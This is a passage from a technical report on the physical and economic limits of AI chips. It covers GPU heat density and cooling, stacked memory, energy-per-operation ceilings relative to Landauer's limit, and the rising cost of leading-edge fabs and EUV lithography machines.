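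From the H100 to Rubin at full power, the heat from each GPU more than tripled, but the heat from each square centimetre rose by just over half because the silicon area doubled. The larger area gives the heat a wider path out, and better cold plates and interface materials had to handle the increase per square centimetre. *DeepStack* (2026) likewise puts Rubin at 1.34 watts per square millimetre or more, and attributes the cooling to liquid metal and to cold plates with very fine channels.

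Future racks may produce much more heat. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes a rack with 576 GPU dies that Nvidia planned for 2027, although plans for unreleased hardware often change. Water flowing at about 860 litres a minute could carry away 600 kilowatts of heat.

### Channels in the silicon

The lid and interface layers between a cold plate and the silicon hold heat in. Microfluidic cooling removes these layers and brings the liquid directly to the silicon. *AI chips are getting hotter*, written by Bolgar for Microsoft, describes a system the company tested in 2025. Its engineers etched channels about as wide as a human hair into the back of a chip. They tried straight channels and, with the Swiss startup Corintis, a branching pattern like the veins of a leaf. AI software helped design the branching pattern so that more coolant reached the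 hot spots.

In laboratory tests, the channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent. These results are consistent, because a chip that heats up only 35 percent as much per watt can use about 2.9 times the power (1 ÷ 0.35) at the same temperature. Both are Microsoft's own best results, and both vary with the chip and the workload. Microsoft also cooled a working server, but it was running software for a simulated video meeting, which is a less demanding test than months of AI training.

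Manufacturing is the harder part. The channels must be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon, and the package must never leak. Microsoft's team went through four designs in a year. Narrow channels also need more pressure to push liquid through. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) describes a design by Wu and colleagues that fed the channels through a separate distribution layer and a layer of tiny jets, which lowered the pressure needed and improved cooling where the jets struck.

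Water removes far more heat when it boils, because turning it into steam absorbs much more energy than warming it. Huo and Sun (2025), in *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink*, ran water through fine channels to cool silicon carbide, a material for power electronics. They removed 1,682 watts per square centimetre, almost twenty times the H100's average, with only 70 milliwatts of pumping power. At a higher flow they removed 2,500. But silicon carbide devices can run above 175 °C. Water at normal pressure boils at 100 °C, which is too hot for the memory in an AI package, so a GPU would need a different liquid or a lower pressure. The experiment is good evidence that a liquid can remove far more heat per square centimetre than an H100 produces, but only weak evidence of how much cooling an AI chip could use in practice.

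### Future nodes and power from the back

James Myers and colleagues at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, simulated how hot future process nodes would run. Jacobs reports in *Rising power density and heat threaten the future of advanced semiconductors* that they expect power density to rise by 12 to 15 percent from the A10 node to the later A5 node, which would make a chip about 9 degrees hotter at the same voltage. A10 should arrive around 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's account of imec's roadmap.

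Jacobs suggests that such an increase could mean the difference between stable operation and "catastrophic thermal runaway" in a data centre. This seems overstated. A GPU that gets too hot slows down, and cutting thermal resistance by 11 to 13 percent would cancel the increase. If microfluidic cooling performed as well in production as it did in Microsoft's best tests, it would offset seven to nine such increases.

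Backside power delivery could also make hot spots worse. In most chips, the wires that supply power share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side, where they can be thicker and lose less voltage. The chip can then run at a lower supply voltage and produce less heat. But to reach the transistors from behind, the manufacturer has to grind away most of the silicon that spreads heat sideways. imec (2025) estimates that the temperature could rise by about 14 degrees.

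That figure depends heavily on the details of the simulation. *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power in BSPDN-Enabled 2.5D/3D Chiplet-based Systems-in-Package* (2025) cites the 14-degree penalty for a single flat chip, but reports the opposite from its own finer-grained simulation with realistic power distributions. Until engineers measure comparable products, the 14 degrees should be treated as a warning about hot spots, not as a fixed penalty of the technology.

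### Stacked chips

Stacking dies puts more transistors into a package without shrinking them, so it is an obvious way to continue once shrinking slows, but it is also where heat limits designers most. Two identical logic dies that each give off 86 watts per square centimetre can each be cooled through their own surface when they sit side by side, but stacking them sends 172 watts through every square centimetre of the upper surface. If one die alone ran 50 degrees above its coolant, the upper die in the stack would run about 100 degrees above it. The lower die would be hotter still, because its heat has to cross the upper die and the bonds between them.

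To get back to 50 degrees with the same cooling, the two-die stack would have to run twice the transistors on the power of a single die. It might still be worth building, since shorter wires save energy and slower circuits can run at a slightly lower voltage, but its performance would fall well short of double that of a single die.

Stacking memory on a GPU can make the GPU much hotter, even though memory produces much less heat than logic. imec simulated a GPU with four HBM stacks on top, each made of twelve memory dies, and cooling above them. Under a realistic AI training load, the GPU reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory sat beside it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Memory contributes only 30 of the 400 watts in Ray and colleagues' A100 model, so most of a difference like this must come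 from the longer path that heat takes out of the GPU.

The imec researchers then lowered the peak temperature to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, improving the silicon that conducts heat around them, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the clock speed took the temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C and made training steps 28 percent slower. Myers argues that the package still beats the side-by-side design because it does more work for its size. That helps where space is short, but a buyer who pays by the GPU would still notice the lost speed.

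In a follow-up, *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026) turned the memory dies on edge, like books on a shelf, and put strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to conduct heat upwards. Their reference design, with flat memory dies covering the GPU, peaked at 121.7 °C, while the upright version with silicon strips and the same amount of memory peaked at 103.4 °C. Taller stacks ran hotter with every material, and copper or diamond lowered the peak by tens of degrees.

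Adding more memory used up that gain. With copper strips and a stack 5 millimetres high, the peak temperature was 100.2 °C with 337 gigabytes of memory and 118.7 °C with 674. A diamond version of the same height reached 86.9 °C in its simplest arrangement, still slightly above the 85 °C at which memory starts to lose bandwidth in Ray and colleagues' model. Chen and colleagues recommend the shortest stack. In their simulations of training a language model on 8 to 32 GPUs, more memory and bandwidth soon stopped helping because the GPUs' arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

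The order of the layers also matters. Ray and colleagues got up to 3.7 percent more performance with the GPU above the memory, next to the cooling, than below it. *Thermal Insights of 3-D BS-PDN in Cloud Server SoC Using TCAD Modeling* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) simulated an 80-core server chip that combined stacking with backside power. With memory on top, the chip ran about 20 degrees hotter than a flat chip with ordinary power wiring. Uneven power increased the difference, but putting the logic on top limited it to about 15 degrees.

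A stacked chip can be useful without running as hard as a flat one. Many AI systems spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they answer users' requests, and stacked memory can deliver that data faster. *DeepStack*'s best designs for this work stay under 80 watts per square centimetre, well below what Rubin's cooling handles. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, which assumed that stacking quadruples memory bandwidth, stacked systems lost more speed to throttling than side-by-side ones but were still faster overall. Heat is a much tighter limit on stacks of logic, because every layer does arithmetic and produces heat in proportion.

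Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft suggests separating stacked chips with tiny pillars and letting liquid coolant flow around the pillars, according to Bolgar. Each layer would then have its own surface for cooling, but the gaps would lengthen the connections that stacking is meant to shorten.

### Energy in and heat out

Power and heat are separate limits on a chip. Every watt that enters the chip has to leave it as heat, but different equipment supplies the electricity and removes the heat. If a data centre has used up its electricity supply, better cold plates won't let it run another GPU. It could also have plenty of electricity but be unable to use more of it in a stack of chips already at its maximum temperature. Some people argue that heat already limits GPUs, and that extra transistors are useless unless each one uses less energy, but their argument depends on the two limits being the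 same.

Rubin's power settings suggest that electricity is a tighter limit than cooling for flat chips. Nvidia offers a default setting of 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and another of 2,300 watts for the most performance, according to Chu and colleagues. The higher setting raises the power of the whole rack by 20 percent and performance by much less. If voltage must rise in step with clock speed, power grows with the cube of the speed, and 28 percent more power makes a GPU only about 9 percent faster. For this reason, and because their sites were short of electricity, several large cloud companies and AI labs have run earlier GPUs below their maximum power, although their cooling could have removed the extra heat.

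Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and everything that supports it. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for other processors, networking and cooling, so Nvidia must also be planning to run the GPUs at a lower power setting.

Nvidia's choice of 45 °C cooling water also suggests that it is not struggling to keep its chips from overheating. Water at 25 °C would increase the temperature difference between coolant and chip from 50 to 70 degrees, and the same cold plates could remove 40 percent more heat. Nvidia chose the warmer water because dry coolers can supply it without refrigeration, which leaves more of a site's electricity for computing.

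Cooling hardware is not expensive by the standards of AI equipment, either. DIGITIMES estimates that liquid cooling for a Vera Rubin rack costs about $55,710, or $774 per GPU. That is under 3 percent of the $30,000 that Epoch AI assumed an H100 costs. The cooling costs 17 percent more than in the previous rack, while the power each GPU draws has risen by at least half.

The best evidence that cooling could become a limit comes from companies that have to cool the next generations of chips. Sashi Majety of Microsoft told Bolgar that in as little as five years, anyone still relying heavily on traditional cold plates would be "stuck". Microsoft was promoting an alternative, but it also buys GPUs in enormous numbers and has no reason to invent the problem. The warning is only about cold plates, though, and Microsoft was already testing the alternative.

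Delivering power to a chip also has physical limits. At a supply voltage of around 0.7 volts, a 2,300-watt GPU needs a current of about 3,300 amperes. Wires lose some of the power as heat, and this loss grows with the square of the current, so doubling the power at the same voltage quadruples the loss unless designers add more metal. Voltage converters close to the chip create hot spots, according to *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (2026). In the Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia uses liquid to cool even the busbar, the metal conductor that distributes the electricity.

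## How much more computation can each joule yield?

When electricity is scarce, a developer can do more computation only by doing more per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that the most efficient possible chip of the present kind would do about 200 times as much arithmetic per joule as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Achieving that improvement will be harder than past progress suggests, because most recent gains came from shorter number formats and specialised circuits, and designers can't repeat those steps many more times.

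### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that ordinary computation can use. Resetting a bit to 0 destroys information, because afterwards nobody can tell whether it used to be a 0 or a 1. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the memory by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

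**kT ln 2**

of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Experimenters confirmed this in 2012, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Logic gates erase information too. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and the output doesn't always reveal what the inputs were.

The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the Landauer limit. Each operation involves switching transistors around 14,000 times, and each switch, including its wiring, uses about 17,000 times the Landauer limit.

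No reliable chip could get down to the minimum. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates the two states, and random thermal motion sometimes carries it over a barrier of height E. The probability is

p = e^(−E/kT)

With an energy barrier of only kT ln 2, a bit's error probability p is one half, so its value is random. For a switch that simply tilts towards its new state, *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* derives a minimum energy of kT ln(1/p). Limiting errors to one in a million switches would need 14 kT per switch, or 20 times Landauer's minimum. An H100 goes through about 5 × 10²⁶ switching cycles a year, so limiting it to one error a year would need 61 kT per switch, almost 90 times Landauer's minimum.

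Other estimates are similar. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) doubles the formula to 2kT ln(1/p) for a practical switch, because the methods that use less energy need extremely precise timing. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) uses 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and adds that neural networks could use less because they tolerate some errors. Today's chips still use about a hundred times that 100 kT figure per switch.

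### Wires and memory

Part of the switching energy charges wires. Shrinking a transistor reduces its own capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per unit length hardly changes with its size. According to Ho and colleagues, it has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging a one-millimetre wire takes 10⁻¹³ joules, about 2,000 times as much as an average switching cycle in an H100. Engineers predicted this in the 1990s. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* calculated that with 100-nanometre technology, a one-millimetre wire would use about 1,200 times the energy of the smallest transistor.

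Most wires on a chip are much shorter than a millimetre, so the overall split is more even. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* puts the share of wires, and of the repeaters that boost their signals, at 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy. The cost climbs steeply once data has to travel far. Ho and colleagues give these rough figures, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
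| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing one operation with it. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) considers a language model with 7 billion parameters, the learned numbers that a model multiplies its inputs by. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read all 14 gigabytes of parameters. At 20,000 femtojoules per bit, typical of the memory in phones and laptops, reading them takes 2.24 joules. The arithmetic would take about 0.002 joules at 150 femtojoules per operation.

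The paper treats the energy used to read parameters from memory as an unavoidable minimum per token, but a chip that serves many users can read the parameters once and use them for many tokens. If each read served a thousand tokens, memory access and arithmetic would use about the same amount of energy. Training processes text in very large batches, so it uses much less energy per token on memory access than answering a single user does.

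### A model of the best possible chip

Ho and colleagues set out to find the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches per FLOP) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²)**

They leave out leakage, which they expect to stay negligible in an optimised chip, and two smaller losses. Because shorter numbers need less energy, they consider a chip that works with 4-bit numbers (FP4). For each input they choose a wide range:

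| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates for reliable switching, widened slightly |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps only a tenth switch each time, but control circuits can add ten times as many |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | From a tenfold improvement to today's value |
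| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of the gates, as in the H100 |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One wire for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | From the lowest that seems workable to the industry roadmap's projection |

At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), a switch takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and an operation needs 300 switches, for a total of 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The wires add 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. So even in an ideal chip, wires would use about as much energy as transistors.

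The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, and the standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five in either direction.

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so they converted the result to 16 bits. They assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of its bit width, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100, hence the 207-fold headroom.

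### How far to trust the 207

The number of switches per FLOP matters most, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the variance in the result. Its range spans a factor of 100, and it multiplies both halves of the formula. It is also the hardest to estimate from physics, because it depends on how much control circuitry a useful chip needs. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need.

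Voltage comes next because it is squared, which turns a sixfold range into a 36-fold one. The model's estimates are more optimistic than the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, which projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, no fall in wire capacitance over 15 years, and gates still 38 nanometres apart in 2037. With those three values and the model's middle estimates for the rest, efficiency would be only about ten times the H100's. The roadmap is a forecast for 2037 and the model estimates a final limit, so both can be right. But most of the 207-fold gain depends on wires and voltages that chipmakers do not expect within a decade.

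The rule for converting between number formats is partly right. Long multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so two 4-bit numbers need 16 one-bit products and two 16-bit numbers need 256. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has used the same rule, and The Next Platform reports a 16-fold gain in energy efficiency when switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers.

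Current chips follow the rule from 16 bits to 8, but not from 8 to 4. According to Nvidia's data sheet, Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, so the first halving makes it more than four times as fast and the second only twice. AMD lists almost the same ratios for its MI455X, launched in July 2026. One likely reason is that the energy for moving a number grows in proportion to its length, so the saving shrinks once multiplication uses little energy. Peak speeds are an indirect test of the rule, because they also depend on how much silicon the designers gave to each format. With Rubin's ratio of about nine between 4-bit and 16-bit speeds instead of the assumed 16, the H100's headroom would be about 380-fold.

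Mixing up the formats can cause larger errors than that. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the 4-bit ceiling to cap the world's computation at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The same reasoning would give a cap 16 times lower for 16-bit arithmetic. Ho and colleagues' estimate works out to 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one, but *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites them in support of a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. Rubin already does 4-bit operations for about 51 femtojoules at its default power setting, which is below that floor.

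The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit number from memory takes the same energy as 390 operations on Rubin, or 94,000 on the ideal chip. Unless memory also became more efficient, the ideal chip would have to use each number tens of thousands of times per read to benefit from such efficient arithmetic.

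It also excludes technologies that might go past the ceiling:

- **Reversible logic** avoids erasing information and recovers the charge from each switch, so it can in principle escape Landauer's minimum. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a general-purpose computer can work this way, if its users are willing to compute slowly, according to *Molecular Electronics*. Superconducting circuits cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero have used less than the minimum, but had not scaled to large sizes when *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* reviewed them.
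- **Analogue and in-memory computing** represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents, or do the multiplication where the parameters are stored. In-memory designs save much of the energy of moving data. Analogue designs give up some accuracy, which neural networks can partly tolerate.
- **Optical links** carry data as light, so they don't have to charge a long wire. They are already in use between machines. The Ethernet switch in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has optics built into its package, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. They do nothing to make the arithmetic itself cheaper.

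The brain's efficiency suggests that other designs could do much better than current chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as today's AI hardware, so its efficiency could be below or above the CMOS ceiling.

### What is left after Rubin

AMD's MI455X is slightly newer than Rubin, but AMD has not published its power draw. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, which would make it about as efficient as Rubin at 4 bits. Rubin has two power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Nvidia does not state which one the data sheet's peak speeds require, so the table gives Rubin's efficiency at both.

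| Format | H100 (FLOP per joule) | Rubin (FLOP per joule) | Estimated ceiling | Rubin's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 to 170-fold |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 to 150-fold |
| FP4 | not available | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 to 310-fold |

At 4 bits, Rubin seems to have more room for improvement than the H100 had, although it is the better chip. This is because, under the conversion rule, the H100 would have been 16 times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16 bits, while Rubin's real 4-bit circuits are only about nine times as efficient as its 16-bit ones. For a whole 100-megawatt site, including networking and cooling, Nvidia's specifications give 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule and a headroom of about 340-fold.

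Progress since the H100 also depends heavily on the number format. At 1,800 watts, Rubin does 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of about 36 percent a year over the roughly four years between the chips. At 16 bits it does only 1.6 times as many, a gain of 12 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists a Meta chip, the MTIA, that already did up to 2.1 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, about as many as Rubin.

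### Where the gains came from

From 1946 to 2000, computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Since 2000 it has doubled every 2.7 years, Ho and colleagues report, and GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic improved at the same rate over about 15 years. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware grows 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gave that rate in 2026.

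Better transistors account for little of the recent growth. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) calculated that Nvidia's chips became about 5,000 times faster at running AI models in 12 years. Their power rose about fourfold, so efficiency improved 1,250-fold. He divided the gain in speed as follows:

| Source | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 times |
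| Specialised instructions | 12.5 times |
| Better manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros in the data (sparsity) | 2 times |
| More silicon per chip | 2 times |

A threefold gain in 12 years is just under 10 percent a year, about the same as A14 offers. By this measure, the contribution of new process nodes has been small for more than a decade and hasn't collapsed. Other improvements hid how small it was.

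The latest steps fit the same pattern. In a 2023 talk, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally credited number formats with a factor of 16 and manufacturing with 2.5. Blackwell, the next chip after the H100, was five times as fast. Almost all of the gain came from halving the width of the number format again and using twice the silicon, while the improved process added a factor of about 1.2.

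Specialised instructions save energy because each one does more arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data takes about 30 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) on the older process behind Dally's figures. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers does 160 picojoules of arithmetic for about the same overhead, which is then only 16 percent of the arithmetic energy. Designers can't gain another factor of 12 this way, because removing the remaining overhead would save only about 14 percent of the total energy.

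Number formats can only shrink so far as well. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and two more halvings leave a single bit. Even if AI models still worked well with such crude numbers, nearly all the energy would soon go to things other than arithmetic. Dally described designs that need 10 femtojoules per multiply-and-add, and in Tech Design Forum's *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally* he said of such chips that "it becomes all about moving the data around."

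He still expected about another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. One of Nvidia's test chips makes this plausible. Built on a 5-nanometre process, it did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when running at 0.46 volts on inputs that were half zeros. That is about five times as many as Rubin does on a newer process. But the test chip was tiny and slow. At its lowest clock speed, 152 megahertz, this design would need about ten times as much silicon to match one Rubin GPU. Designers can therefore improve energy efficiency by using more chip area, but this is worthwhile only while silicon is cheap compared with electricity.

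### From headroom to years

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take about 21 years from the H100, until the early 2040s. If efficiency improved only through new process nodes, at A14's rate of 33 to 43 percent every three years, it would take 45 to 56 years.

| Headroom | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years | Process gains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (roadmap values for 2037) | 7 years | 9 years | 19 to 24 years |
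| 41-fold (one standard deviation low) | 11 years | 14 years | 31 to 39 years |
| 207-fold | 16 years | 21 years | 45 to 56 years |
| 1,040-fold (one standard deviation high) | 21 years | 27 years | 58 to 72 years |

The date depends more on the rate of progress than on the ceiling. At the 2.7-year rate, a fivefold error in the ceiling moves the date by only about six years. The faster rates apply only if designers keep finding savings as large as the ones they have just used up, and the last column applies if they find none. If Dally's tenfold gain is all that remains from design, manufacturing has to supply the other factor of 21, which takes 25 to 32 years at A14's pace. Progress would probably slow well before reaching the ceiling, because the last improvements in voltage and wiring are the hardest.

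### Electricity and the price of a chip

Efficiency also affects the cost of computation, though electricity is much cheaper than the chips that use it. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running at 700 watts for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip sold for $30,000 in August 2023, so electricity would add about a tenth to its cost.

At 1,800 watts and the same electricity price, a Rubin GPU would use about $7,900 of electricity over five years. Including its share of the site's networking and cooling raises the power to 2,500 watts and the cost to about $11,000. In less efficient sites, only about 60 percent of the electricity may go to useful work, according to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. The cost would then be closer to $13,000.

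Rubin's price is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says only that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If a Rubin GPU cost $40,000, the electricity for the GPU alone would add 20 percent to that price, twice the percentage for the H100. The GPU would have to cost $79,000 for electricity to add only 10 percent.

Much of a chip's price is the seller's markup. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the cost of electricity was already becoming comparable to the cost of making one more chip, so stronger competition between chipmakers could quite quickly make electricity a large part of the total cost of computing. If the price of an H100's worth of computing power fell to $3,000 and its efficiency stayed the same, electricity would be half the cost of buying and running it for five years, and further cuts in chip prices could at most halve the total.

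## Why does each new fab cost more, and what does that do to the price of a transistor?

A leading-edge fab cost about $2 billion in 1995 and costs roughly $28 billion today. Transistors still became cheaper for most of that time, because newer fabs processed more silicon and each generation packed more transistors into it. At reported prices, however, a transistor on TSMC's N2 process costs more than one on N3. A new fab adds only a few hundred dollars to the cost of an AI accelerator that sells for around $30,000.

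### Rock's law

Rock's law is the rule that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, the investor who raised Intel's first money. Some people call it Moore's second law, because Gordon Moore drew attention to the same trend. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies the four-year doubling to the cost of a fab's tools instead of the whole plant.

Equipment prices have followed the rule closely over the long run. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel fitted out its first factory in 1968. He expected a production lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That is a doubling every 2.9 years from 1968. The standard machine for advanced chips now costs $200 million, according to Reuters'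 *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, so the price has doubled only about every seven years since the late 1990s. Over the whole 58 years, the price doubled every 4.1 years on average, which matches the rule only because fast growth in the first half offset slow growth in the second.

The cost of a whole fab has risen much more slowly than the law predicts. The table compares the costs of later plants with a projection that starts from Moore's 1995 figure and doubles every four years.

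| Year | Plant | Cost | Wafers per month | Rock's law from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Fabs then under construction | over $2 billion | about 22,000 (200 mm) | $2 billion |
| 1998 | Moore's forecast for the next generation | $3 billion | about 22,000 (200 mm) | $3.4 billion |
| 2015 | Samsung, memory and processors | $14 billion | not stated | $64 billion |
| 2018 | TSMC, N5, first three phases | $17 billion | over 80,000 | $108 billion |
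| 2022 | 3-nanometre fab, estimate | $20 billion | 50,000 | $215 billion |
| 2025 | 2-nanometre fab, estimate | $28 billion | 50,000 | $362 billion |

The N5 figure comes from Patel and Ahmad (2022), *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*. The last two rows are estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), reported in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Other figures for the same nodes are close. Design & Reuse's *TSMC's 3nm Fab Could Cost $20 Billion* reports that Morris Chang, then TSMC's chairman, also gave $20 billion for a 3-nanometre fab. PhoneArena's *TSMC's new 2nm chip production fab will cost it how much?* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of $33.9 billion for TSMC's planned 2-nanometre site in Taichung.

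A rise from $2 billion to $28 billion in thirty years means the cost of a new fab doubled about every eight years, half the rate Rock's law predicts. The law was probably more accurate before 1995. Counting back from $2 billion in that year, it gives $1 billion for 1991 and about $350 million for 1985. The 1991 figure fits Moore's remark in 1995 that the days of "mere billion dollar plants" had passed.

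A plant's cost also depends on its size. Moore's standard fab processed 5,000 wafers a week, each with less than half the area of a modern 300-millimetre wafer. If the $2 billion plants were that size, they cost about $210,000 per modern wafer's worth of monthly capacity. TSMC's N5 plant cost almost the same, $213,000 ($17 billion ÷ 80,000 wafers a month). So for 23 years, fabs grew more expensive mainly because they grew larger.

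That changed with the latest nodes. IBS's estimates are equivalent to $400,000 per wafer of monthly capacity for a 3-nanometre fab and $560,000 for a 2-nanometre one. The jump from N5 is partly an artefact, because TSMC's $17 billion covered only the initial construction and equipment. Patel and Ahmad make a cleaner comparison at TSMC's Arizona site, where total spending for the same monthly capacity is 38 to 55 percent higher for N3 than for N5. Combined with IBS's 40 percent increase from N3 to N2, this means that the same capacity cost about twice as much for N2 as it had for N5, which entered production less than six years earlier. At constant capacity, fab costs are now rising nearly as fast as Rock's law predicts.

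### Machines, steps and clean air

About 80 percent of the initial cost of a fab goes on equipment, according to Patel and Ahmad. The best-known items are ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The size of the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print follows from its light and its optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the process, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors. The mirrors have to be smoother than those of the Hubble telescope. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore 2006) gives the reflectivity of each mirror as 60 to 70 percent, so ten mirrors in a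 row would pass less than 3 percent of the light.

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest feature they can print 40 percent smaller. They cost about $400 million each, twice as much as a standard EUV machine. Prices have risen slightly since *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million* (Tom's Hardware) gave $380 million for a High-NA machine and $183 million for a standard one. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans to raise the price of the standard machines further. ASML can charge these prices because no other company makes EUV machines.

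Besides printing smaller features, a High-NA machine can replace two exposures with one. A manufacturer can print lines that are too fine for one exposure by splitting the pattern between two, but each exposure needs its own coating, etching and cleaning. TSMC's first version of N3 had about 25 EUV layers, almost twice as many as N5. Its replacement, N3E, has 19, partly because TSMC relaxed some of the dimensions and went back to single exposures. If a High-NA machine handled as many wafers an hour as a standard one, a single exposure on it would cost about as much as two ordinary exposures, so the manufacturer would save money only on the extra coating, etching and cleaning.

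TSMC doubted for years that High-NA EUV machines were worth $400 million each, but has now committed to using them from 2030. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start with memory chips in 2028. Intel already uses the machines on selected layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. Ten systems were running at four customers by September 2026, and Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, argues that adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the cost.

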